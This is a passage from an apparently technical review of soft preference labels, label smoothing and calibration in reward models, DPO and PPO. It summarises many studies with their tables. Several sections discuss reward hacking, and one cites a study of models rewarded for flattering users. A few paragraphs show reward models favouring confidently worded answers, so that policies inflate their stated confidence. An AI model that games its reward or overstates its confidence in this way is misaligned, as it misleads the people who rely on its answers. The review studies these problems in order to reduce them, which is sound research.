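At β = 0.1, a commonly used value, the tuned policy almost never produces the response that 30% of judges prefer, even though the preference probability remains perfectly calibrated. Training moves the policy toward this exact solution but may stop before reaching it.

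This is not always a fault. If A is the correct answer to an arithmetic problem and 30% of judges were careless, the policy should not give the wrong answer 30% of the time. But the response probability no longer indicates how divided the judges were or how likely the answer is to be right.

Constant smoothing barely changes the outcome. With ε = 0.1, the preference probability becomes 0.66 and the factor falls from about 4,800 to 760, but A still gets 99.9% of the probability. Bringing the policy back to 70% would require the reward model to predict a preference of 52%, with ε at about 0.45, which would badly misrepresent the judges' preferences. Setting β to 1 would also bring the policy back to 70%, without distorting the reward model.

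For a pair with one judgment, ε = 0.1 gives a target of 0.9, so the largest factor that training aims for is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. This is an improvement over hard labels, which set no limit, but its practical effect depends on response length. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, the factor changes the odds by about 12% per token, while in a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, all of it falls on a single token.

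Calibrating the preference model is still worthwhile because the exponent 1/β magnifies its errors. If the reward model overstated the 70% preference as 80%, the factor at β = 0.1 would be about a million instead of 4,800. Soft labels can reduce the policy overconfidence that comes from such errors, but they don't change the exponent.

### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

The starting policy also distorts preferences. If β = 1 and the starting policy produces B nine times as often as A, the tuned policy will produce A only 21% of the time, even though 70% of judges prefer A. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse, where the policy almost entirely ignores a minority preference. They prove that the bias remains even when the reward model represents human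 preferences perfectly, and that replacing the KL divergence with others of the same family does not remove it.

Their remedy changes the penalty. They look for a function R such that maximizing the average of r + R(π) gives a policy with the same proportions as the reward model, so that π is proportional to e^r. Setting the derivative to zero for each response gives

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant

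The solution is R(π) = −log π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The policy should therefore maximize

average r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The second term averages to the policy's entropy, so the objective favors varied responses. This term is equivalent to the usual KL penalty with β = 1 and a starting policy that gives every possible response the same probability. At the optimum, if one response is preferred to another with 70% probability, the policy is 2.3 times as likely to produce the preferred one.

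Applying the entropy term directly failed because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the term rewards the policy for producing them too. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is, token by token) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting policy, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

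To test this version, they sampled two responses per prompt and computed each response's share under the policy and under the reward model. The average KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still large, equivalent to the policy giving one response a 100% share when the reward model gives it 21%.

The measure is sensitive to response length, which is a weakness. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses. A policy might recommend tea in most of its answers, using a thousand different wordings, and still give each wording less probability than a one-line answer recommending coffee. Some of the measured divergence may therefore reflect length rather than a neglected minority.

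Xiao and colleagues want matching only for opinion-based prompts with no single correct answer. Soft labels that record the split among judges would supply the right proportions for those prompts, but the odds in the starting policy and the size of β would still distort those proportions. The closest analogue of label smoothing for a policy is an entropy bonus. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of models rewarded for flattering their users, suggests using one to limit overconfidence.

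### Reward models that favour confident wording

A reward model can also inflate a policy's stated confidence if it favors responses that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response, choosing the numbers at random. They also compared versions of the same response that differed only in this line. For the responses that human labels marked as better, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence version 2,884 times and the low-confidence version 89 times. For the worse responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374.

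ArmoRM chose the better response in 92% of pairs when the responses stated no confidence level. That share fell to 41% when the better response stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence. A DPO-trained model, scored by its implicit reward, had a milder form of the same bias.

Leng and colleagues tested three remedies:

- PPO-M trains the reward model on extra comparisons. A good response should score higher when it states high confidence, and a bad response should score higher when it states low confidence. The policy then learns from the corrected reward model through PPO.
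- PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It scores the response without the confidence line and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. A response that beats the average earns extra reward for high confidence, and one that falls short earns extra reward for low confidence.
- CDPO, or calibrated DPO, adds the comparisons from PPO-M to the DPO loss. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with cDPO, the version of DPO with softened labels.

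The formula for PPO-C is

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − running average) · (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If an answer scores one point above the average and states 90% confidence, it gains 0.8. If it scores one point below the average and states the same confidence, it loses 0.8.

The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for Llama 3 8B when it reasons step by step. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, CommonsenseQA contains everyday reasoning questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

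| Dataset | Before PPO | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.193 | 0.177 | 0.156 | 0.117 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.329 |

Across two models, six datasets and two styles of prompt, PPO-C had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 settings, and PPO-M did in 23. The evidence that PPO itself damages calibration is weaker than Leng and colleagues suggest, because PPO raised the ECE in only 11 of the 24 settings. Accuracy also often rose, for example from 55% to 74% on GSM8K, which narrows the gap between accuracy and high stated confidence.

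The results for CDPO are also less uniform than the paper's summary implies. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, CDPO lowered the ECE from DPO's 0.177 to 0.051, but further DPO training on the same pairs, without the confidence comparisons, already lowered it to 0.116. On SciQ, a set of science questions, further DPO training reached an ECE of 0.015, while CDPO reached 0.097, slightly worse than the original DPO model.

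PPO-M and CDPO add hard-labelled comparisons that teach the model when high confidence should be rewarded, and neither method softens any labels. Constant smoothing adds no such information. It might shrink the reward gap between "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2", but as long as the gap stays positive, the policy earns more reward by writing 9. Labels based on several judges could help only if the judges had compared confident and cautious versions of wrong answers and rated the confident ones lower.

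### Confidence after each tuning method

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared tuning methods by training Qwen3-4B, an open chat model, on the same data for 1,600 steps with each method. These were supervised tuning on correct answers, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

Confidence was measured from the model's response probabilities, not from its stated confidence. In classification tasks, it was the probability the model gave its chosen label. For open-ended answers, the model was asked whether its answer was correct, and its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" were compared. Besides ECE, the reported results include AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

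| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The ECE fell under all three methods, but supervised tuning repaired most of Qwen3-4B's miscalibration, while GRPO and DPO repaired little of it. The experiment does not show that GRPO or DPO damages a well-calibrated model, because Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning. DPO also made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and on GSM8K the AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

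Calibration matters when a system acts on the model's confidence. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer to a trivia question fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all of the model's confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised tuning, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%, so developers could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

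Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to what each method fits. Supervised tuning fits the probabilities of answers, so these tend to match the frequencies in the data. DPO fits the probability that one response beats another, which depends only on how much the odds between the two have changed from the starting policy. A soft label sets a finite target for that change but doesn't determine how probable either response should be, so a policy can fit the label perfectly and still be overconfident in its answers.

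Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried using label smoothing to restore calibration after preference tuning. They trained four released models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. On new questions from the same sources, smoothing lowered the ECE of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.195 to 0.190. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.113 and also beat smoothing on the other three models. Fine-tuning on the correct answers with hard labels lowered it to 0.024. That result is odd because softer labels on the same questions should lower confidence further, and differences in the training set-up may be responsible. On questions from a different source, smoothing did better than temperature scaling for one of the four models, OLMo 2 7B, with an ECE of 0.050 against 0.116.

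Overconfidence also grows in training that uses no preferences. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks released models through successive stages of tuning and reports that DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests why training with verifiable rewards does not correct this overconfidence. It sampled 64 outputs per question and recorded the model's probability for its final answer in each one. The samples did not cover a useful range of confidence levels, so reinforcement learning had few cautious answers to reward. Softer preference labels cannot change this because training with verifiable rewards uses no preference labels.

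## Information lost by softening every pair equally

Constant smoothing gives a near tie and a clear win the same target. Work on image classifiers suggests that this makes the network's outputs carry less information about individual examples, a loss that does not show up in accuracy or calibration. Labels that vary with the strength of each preference should avoid this loss, but there is still little evidence that they make better reward models.

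### Accurate teachers with worse students

Müller and colleagues noticed the problem while repeating a distillation experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained the first teacher on hard labels with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It misclassified 0.67% of the test images, and a smaller student trained to match it misclassified 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%.

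That comparison changed two things, since the smoothed teacher also had no dropout. Another experiment, on CIFAR-10, varied only the targets. The teacher's accuracy rose as the smoothing factor α increased, up to α = 0.6. Yet students of the smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than a student trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Every student of the hard-label teacher beat that baseline.

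Müller and colleagues' explanation is that smoothing removes information from the teacher's scores for the wrong classes. A teacher trained on hard labels can give "cat" a much higher score on one picture of a dog than on another, and the student learns from the difference. Smoothing gives every wrong class the same target on every picture, which pushes the teacher toward the same set of scores for all dogs and pushes their internal features into tight clusters. A student that copies these scores learns little beyond the label.

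They tested this by estimating mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They took 600 training pictures of airplanes and dogs and computed the difference between the network's scores for the two classes. They added noise by randomly cropping and flipping each picture. If every picture had its own distinctive difference, the mutual information would be log 600, or about 6.4. If the difference revealed only which class a picture belonged to, it would be log 2, or about 0.69. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, until it was only slightly above log 2.

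A reward margin is also a difference between two scores. A margin with only log 2 of information would show which response won, but not how clearly.

### When smoothing and distillation are compatible

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, reached the opposite conclusion. On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 teacher (a standard image network) with label smoothing raised the accuracy of a smaller ResNet-18 student from 71.4% to 71.8%, and that of a ResNet-50 student from 76.3% to 77.1%, although the teacher improved by less than 0.1 percentage points. On photographs of 200 bird species, the students gained 1.3 and 1.4 points, but the teacher gained 1.6.

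Shen and colleagues agree that smoothing erases information, but they argue that the loss mainly concerns dissimilar classes, such as poodles and tench, which a student can easily tell apart. For similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, smoothing moves the two groups further apart, which helps the student. The erasure they measured was also slight, with the variation in predicted probabilities within a class falling by about 3% in ResNet-50.

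The disagreement may be due to the temperature T, which flattens the teacher's probabilities before the student copies them. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) repeated the ImageNet experiment at four temperatures. The table gives the students' accuracy.

| Temperature | ResNet-18, hard-label teacher | ResNet-18, smoothed teacher | ResNet-50, hard-label teacher | ResNet-50, smoothed teacher |
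|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| 64 | 66.2% | 65.5% | 74.3% | 74.6% |

Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of wrong classes, but at moderate temperatures only the few similar classes gain noticeably, because the rest start too close to zero. The student then learns to place standard poodles nearer to miniature ones, which undoes the separation that smoothing produced. Shen and colleagues used T = 1, whereas Müller and colleagues' MNIST student matched the teacher's raw scores, which is equivalent to using a high temperature.

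This account fits the ResNet-18 results well but the others less well. The ResNet-50 student did better with the smoothed teacher at every temperature except 2. Temperature also cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Müller and colleagues' smoothed teachers already used T = 1 there. Most of the evidence supports Chandrasegaran and colleagues' advice to combine a smoothed teacher with T = 1, where smoothing usually does no harm and often helps a little. At higher temperatures, smoothing can lower a small student's accuracy by several points.

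### What smoothing removes from a comparison

A comparison has only one wrong answer, so smoothing can erase only the strength of the preference. Suppose 95 of 100 judges would prefer response A to B, and 55 of 100 would prefer C to D, but the dataset holds just one judgment per pair, favouring A and C. Neither hard nor uniformly smoothed labels record that the first preference is much stronger.

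A reward model can still learn the difference from other pairs. Comparisons that resemble A and B will nearly all point the same way, while those that resemble C and D will often conflict. If the model has to fit each group with a single margin, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the following optimal values:

| True preference | Margin, hard labels | Margin, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
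| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Smoothing reduces the clear win's margin by 38% and the near tie's by 20%. This shrinks the differences in strength but keeps their order. The differences disappear only if the network can fit every training pair separately, in which case all margins approach 2.20.

Müller and colleagues likewise tie the erasure of information to almost perfect training accuracy, which their image classifiers had. Their translation network predicted only about 80% of the next words in its training data correctly, and they considered it unclear whether a smoothed or a hard-label teacher would be better in that case. A reward model trained for one pass over disputed comparisons is closer to the translation network, so the MNIST result probably overstates how much information it would lose. More passes would bring it closer to the image classifiers.

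### Why accurate probabilities help

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains the value of graded targets in terms of variance. A training loss estimates, from a limited sample, how well a model would do on all possible examples and labels. Hard labels make this estimate noisier than necessary.

Take a pair on which 70% of judges agree, and a reward model that gives their preferred response a margin of 2. With a single judgment, the loss is 0.13 if the judge sides with the majority and 2.13 otherwise. A target of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.73 every time, which is also the average over many judges. In general, if a share p of judges prefers a response and its margin is d, single judgments add

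p(1 − p)·d²

to the variance of the pair's loss, and a target of exactly p adds nothing. The benefit vanishes when all judges agree or when the margin is zero. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this result follows directly from the law of total variance, and objects that it does not explain why the student should become more accurate. Menon and colleagues do derive a tighter bound on the student's error, but they acknowledge that such bounds may be loose.

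In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. For imperfect targets, Menon and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the training loss is at most

(variance of the loss on one example)/N + (constant × average distance of the targets from the true probabilities)²

where N is the number of examples. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Constant smoothing trades one for the other. With ε = 0.1, it multiplies the variance from disagreement among judges by (1 − 2ε)², or 0.64, but it also moves a true 70% to 66%, and no amount of data corrects that. Smoothing should therefore help most when data are scarce.

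Menon and colleagues tested whether good probabilities matter on an artificial problem where they knew the true ones. They compared a teacher that gave the true probabilities with equally accurate teachers that gave distorted ones, and the undistorted teacher produced the most accurate student. On CIFAR-100, they trained teachers with 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the 14-layer teacher had the best probabilities and produced the best student. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) similarly reports that teachers closer to the true probabilities gave students higher and steadier accuracy.

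This also helps explain how Müller and colleagues' smoothed networks could be well calibrated but poor teachers. A teacher that gives every picture of a dog the same probabilities can match the average frequencies while being wrong about each individual picture.

Menon and colleagues assume in their theory that the teacher and student learn from separate examples, but in many distillation experiments the examples overlap. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes a later analysis in which a well-chosen teacher beats direct training only if the model has more parameters than training examples. Large reward models easily meet that condition.

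### Graded preference labels

The most direct graded label is the share of votes. Asking n judges about a pair divides the p(1 − p)·d² term by n without adding bias. But with 10,000 judgments in total, ten judges on each of 1,000 pairs leave as much label noise in the average loss as one judge on each of 10,000 pairs, and the larger set covers more kinds of responses. By this measure, a developer who pays per judgment and has plenty of responses should buy new pairs rather than repeated votes. Vote shares are more attractive where repeated judgments are cheap, or where a pair is too important for its margin to depend on one judge.

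*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cheaper source of soft labels, the ratings of preference strength that annotators often give and developers then discard. For Llama 3, Meta collected four levels, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", but treated the top two as identical in training and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues would instead assign each level a number and tell annotators what it means. For example, "slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population prefers the response. The number is then used as the label in the usual soft-label loss, with 0.5 for a tie.

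Liu and colleagues assume only that labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer a response, the average label for that pair must be 0.8, whatever scale the annotators use. If annotators can only choose a win or a loss, 80% of the labels must be wins, and their variance is 0.16. If they can also declare a tie, they could choose "tie" 40% of the time and "win" 60% of the time, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. With additional levels at 0.25 and 0.75, the variance can fall to 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit pure noise, and extend the result to DPO. Constant smoothing that changes wins to 0.9 and losses to 0.1 breaks the assumption, because the average label for this pair would be 0.74.

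Real annotators may break it too, because the strength of one person's preference differs from the share of people who agree. If two answers differ only by a misplaced comma, everyone might call the correct one slightly better, and the proposed scale would record unanimous agreement as 75%. The written guideline asks annotators to estimate other people's opinions, but how well they can do this is an empirical question.

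Liu and colleagues' experiments could not settle this question, because they simulated the annotators. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied a probability for each pair, and they drew coarser labels at random so that the averages matched those probabilities. They trained two small reward models on each kind of label. The table gives accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset and on the less familiar pairs in RewardBench.

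| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B, new pairs | Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, new pairs | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Win or loss | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Finer labels made little difference on familiar data but added about 5 points on RewardBench, mostly from the step that introduced ties. This is encouraging for reducing reward hacking, which depends on how a reward model scores unfamiliar responses. But the 27-billion-parameter model led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and finer labels pass on more of its judgment, so part of the gain is distillation from a strong teacher, which human annotators would not provide.

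In a second experiment, which fixed the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties, ties reduced overconfidence far more than they improved ranking. With no ties, the Gemma reward model ranked 93.6% of new pairs correctly, but its loss against the large model's probabilities was 6.48. Answering 50% every time would have given a loss of 0.69, so the model was very overconfident. When a quarter of the comparisons were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 and RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9%. Accuracy dropped to 82.8% when half were ties.

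Where judges or AI models score each response separately, the gap between the scores can set the target. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024), or MMPO, uses these gaps to train reward models and to tune policies directly. Responses rated 9 and 4 out of 10 would get a target closer to 1 than responses rated 7 and 6. In models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, MMPO did better than standard methods on popular benchmarks, overfitted less and was well calibrated. Someone still has to decide how much a one-point gap should change the target probability, and a poor choice would bias every target.

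### The same softening, placed differently

Graded labels usually differ from constant smoothing in the total amount of softening as well as in where it goes. Lin and colleagues separated the two in September 2026. They first gave each training pair a target of

0.9 + 0.1·a

where a is an estimate, between 0.05 and 0.95, of how predictable the recorded preference is. It came from a simple statistical model fitted to features of other pairs. Easily predicted preferences therefore got targets near 0.995 and doubtful ones got targets near 0.905. Lin and colleagues then compared three arrangements:

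- Intact targets stay with the pairs they were computed for.
- Uniform targets replace each value with the average for its data source, which gives the smoothed model described earlier.
- Reassigned targets are the intact values shuffled among pairs from the same source, so that the values are the same but nearly all belong to the wrong pairs.

They trained reward models on each arrangement, and on hard labels, under five training objectives. One was the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The others modify it:

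- NormBT, from *When Distance Distracts*, gives more weight to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations.
- BSR adds its penalty on the average reward in a batch.
- APLOT subtracts an adjustable amount from each margin, based on how similar the responses and their rewards are.
- DARM adds a loss that trains the model to tell a response's real prompt from versions with parts missing.

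Training each combination with three random seeds produced 60 reward models. The table shows how much of the hard-label model's average margin each arrangement retained on new pairs.

| Objective | Uniform | Intact | Reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.829 | 0.896 | 0.818 |
| NormBT | 0.867 | 0.921 | 0.858 |
| BSR | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.831 |
| APLOT | 0.860 | 0.894 | 0.827 |
| DARM | 0.778 | 0.911 | 0.832 |

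Intact targets kept the widest margins under every objective. Their lead over uniform targets is expected, because equal softening gives the lowest average optimal margin. Shuffling does not change that average, so their lead over reassigned targets must have another cause. It may be that the network cannot predict which pairs got which shuffled target, so it learns roughly the average target for every pair. Reassigned targets would then act much like uniform ones, and under three of the five objectives the two differed by only about 0.01.

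The extra margin was also mostly on the more predictable pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, the hard-label model ranked 90% of the more predictable half of the new pairs correctly, and on those pairs intact targets retained 0.123 more of the margin than reassigned ones. On the less predictable half, where the hard-label model's accuracy was 57%, the difference was 0.033. Intact targets thus reduced confidence more where the preference was doubtful, which constant smoothing cannot do.

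Yet this had almost no effect on how well the models predicted preferences. All 15 combinations of soft targets and objectives had accuracy within one percentage point of their hard-label counterparts. Under Bradley-Terry, the differences were −0.09 points for uniform, +0.003 for intact and +0.07 for reassigned targets, so even shuffling the targets did not reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues also rescaled every model's rewards to give the best possible probabilities and compared the remaining loss. Intact targets had lower loss than the other arrangements under all five objectives, but the differences from reassigned targets were too small to rule out chance. Under Bradley-Terry, the loss was 0.5135 for intact targets and 0.5145 for reassigned ones. At this level of softening, the information lost by treating all pairs alike would have improved predictions very little.

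### Superficial edits and a rescaled control

A policy can exploit a reward model that overvalues length, tone or formatting, so Lin and colleagues also measured how much rewards changed when they edited a response. One group of edits lengthened or shortened the response, or added positive, negative, agreeing or disagreeing phrases. Another changed only the formatting, for instance by adding a heading. The table shows how much smaller the average reward change under Bradley-Terry was than with hard labels, as a fraction of the hard-label model's typical margin.

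| Targets | Length and tone edits | Formatting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| Intact | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Reassigned | 0.102 | 0.050 |

A smaller change in reward after the formatting edits is probably an improvement. The length and tone edits are harder to interpret because some cut a response to about 55% of its length, and a good reward model's score should reflect the missing content. Nobody judged the quality of the edited responses.

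The best arrangement also depended on the loss. For length and tone edits, uniform targets reduced the response by 0.030 more than intact targets under Bradley-Terry and by 0.067 more under APLOT. Under NormBT, intact targets reduced it by 0.033 more than uniform targets. The differences under BSR and DARM were too uncertain to show which was better. The cause of the reversal under NormBT is unclear, but developers cannot assume that a smoothing method tested with one loss will behave the same way with another.

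Softening also shrinks rewards, and smaller rewards change less under any edit. To control for this, Lin and colleagues multiplied the hard-label model's rewards by a constant that made its average margin match the soft-label model's on one set of prompts. They then compared how much the two models' rewards changed under edits on other prompts. Rescaling only does what a larger β would do, so the soft-label model's rewards must change less than the rescaled rewards to show that soft labels affect anything except the scale. A positive number in the table means that the soft-label model's rewards changed less.

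| Objective and targets | Length and tone edits | Formatting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, uniform | −0.014 | +0.004 |
| Bradley-Terry, intact | −0.013 | +0.015 |
| Bradley-Terry, reassigned | +0.016 | +0.013 |
| APLOT, uniform | +0.032 | +0.019 |
| APLOT, intact | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| APLOT, reassigned | −0.0003 | +0.016 |

Only uniform targets with APLOT clearly beat the control, and they did so on both kinds of edits. In a wider test of nine formatting changes, their average advantage was 0.011, and added headings contributed the most. Under the standard Bradley-Terry loss, no arrangement did reliably better than rescaling. The apparent benefit of 0.067 from uniform smoothing on length and tone edits disappeared.

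Lin and colleagues report no such control for NormBT, BSR or DARM. Scale cannot explain the reversal under NormBT, because models trained on intact targets had wider margins there and still responded less to edits. It is unknown whether those models would beat a rescaled hard-label model.

The study is a mild test of graded labels. Its lowest target was 0.905, so even a near tie counted as a fairly confident preference, whereas Liu and colleagues gave ties a target of 0.5. The targets came from features of DeBERTa-v3-base, the same small language model the reward models started from, so they may have been unusually easy for the reward models to learn. Results could differ with human vote shares, larger models or longer training. Lin and colleagues did not optimize a policy against any of these reward models, so it is unknown whether the one clear gain, under APLOT, would reduce reward hacking.

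## Confident errors and collapsed representations

Soft labels lower a model's confidence on average, but reward hacking depends on the bad responses that a reward model scores highly. In image classifiers, label smoothing can make wrong predictions look more certain relative to right ones, and it can remove detail from the network's internal features. Both effects could make reward hacking worse. In theory, the first also occurs with preference pairs. The evidence on the second is indirect, because the main studies of smoothed reward models compare the models' scores and not their features.

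### How the smoothing penalty treats mistakes

Zhou and colleagues split the penalty that label smoothing adds for K classes by comparing the correct class with each of the others:

penalty = (α/K) · Σ (z_c − z_k), over classes k that score below the correct class
 + (α/K) · Σ (z_c − z_k), over classes k that score above it

Here z_c is the score of the correct class and z_k the score of another class. The first sum is positive, and training reduces it by narrowing the correct class's lead, which limits overconfidence. The second sum is empty when the network classifies the example correctly and negative when it makes a mistake. After a mistake, the penalty therefore falls as the wrong class's lead grows, an effect Zhou and colleagues call error amplification.

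Their alternative, MaxSup, penalizes the gap between the highest score and the average, whichever class the highest score belongs to. It works the same way as label smoothing when the prediction is correct, but when the prediction is wrong, it lowers the wrong class's score. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer.

| Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | 74.21% |
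| Label smoothing | 75.91% |
| First sum only | 75.98% |
| Second sum only (error amplification) | 73.63% |
| MaxSup | 76.12% |

The error-amplifying term does harm by itself, but the experiment by Zhou and colleagues exaggerates its role in ordinary label smoothing. They tested the two sums separately and divided each by its own number of terms instead of by K. If the correct class ranks second among 1,000, the second sum has a single term, which then gets 1,000 times its usual weight. Dropping the error-amplifying term from label smoothing raised accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points. MaxSup had a clearer advantage over label smoothing in repeated runs with ResNet-50, with 77.7% accuracy against 76.9%.

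### Misordered pairs

With only two classes, the error-amplifying term is no longer a small part of the penalty. When the reward model gives the higher reward to the response the judge rejected, the pair is misordered and the margin d is negative. No class then scores below the judge's choice, so the whole penalty ε·d amplifies the error.

Smoothing still never reverses the correction as long as ε is below 0.5. For a negative margin, σ(d) is below 0.5, so the smoothed gradient, σ(d) − 1 + ε, stays negative, and training keeps moving the margin in the judge's favour. The last column of the table below shows a pairwise version of MaxSup. With two scores, the gap between the highest and the average is |d|/2, so the penalty becomes ε·|d|. This version is an inference from the formula, since Zhou and colleagues tested only image tasks.

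| Margin d | Hard label | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Penalty on \|d\|, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0 | −0.500 | −0.400 | −0.600 |
| −1 | −0.731 | −0.631 | −0.831 |
| −4 | −0.982 | −0.882 | −1.082 |

Smoothing removes a fifth of the correction when the margin is near zero and about a tenth when the pair is badly misordered. The error still shrinks, but more slowly than under hard labels.

The case for a stronger correction depends on whether the model or the label is wrong. Most image labels are correct, so a misclassified picture is usually the network's error. Preference labels are much noisier. Suppose 70% of judges prefer the better response in every pair, and the reward model already ranks every pair as the majority would. With one judgment per pair, 30% of the labels contradict the model even though all its rankings are correct. On those pairs, smoothing's weaker gradient helps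 preserve the correct ranking, while a penalty on |d| would push the model harder towards the wrong label.

The same difference appears in the optimal margins. If a share p of judges prefers one response, and the model must fit many such pairs with a single margin d, a penalty of ε|d| lowers the predicted probability to p − ε. When p is within ε of one half, the optimal margin is instead exactly zero.

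| Share of judges | Margin, hard labels | Margin, smoothing | Margin, penalty on \|d\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 1.73 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |

A pairwise MaxSup would therefore erase weak preferences, which constant smoothing only shrinks. It also would not help in the earlier example with three responses, where the margin backed by a thousand comparisons would fall from 1.0 to 0.54 while the margin from the single unlucky comparison would stay at 2.20. MaxSup's success with images is a weak reason to change the preference loss unless the labels are unusually clean.

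### Confidence as a guide to errors

In selective classification, a classifier answers only when it is confident and leaves the remaining cases to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. The method depends on wrong answers getting lower confidence than right ones. A classifier that gave every right answer a probability of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 would be badly calibrated but ideal for selective classification.

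Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in the amount of label smoothing. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks answered every case, but raised it when they answered only the cases they were most confident about. When at most 1% of the accepted answers were allowed to be wrong, the smoothed networks could answer almost no cases.

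Xia and colleagues then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The sketches were unlike the training data. They accepted the most confident 10% of predictions, or 9,088 images. The table shows the errors a ResNet-50 made on those images.

| Smoothing | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
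| α = 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| α = 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| α = 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Most of the additional errors were on sketches. With α = 0.3, twice as many sketches were in the most confident tenth as with hard labels, and 27% of them were wrong, compared with 6%. A vision transformer had the same problem to a lesser degree: its overall error rate rose from 1.4% to 6.0%. This is worrying for preference tuning, because a policy also finds inputs unlike the training data and favours those that score highly.

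Smoothing would not cause this if the network fitted all examples equally well. It changes every target probability by the same formula, which preserves their order. But networks fit some examples better than others. Xia and colleagues compared the gradients with and without smoothing and found that smoothing adds a downward push on the highest score equal to

α · (1 − P_error − 1/K)

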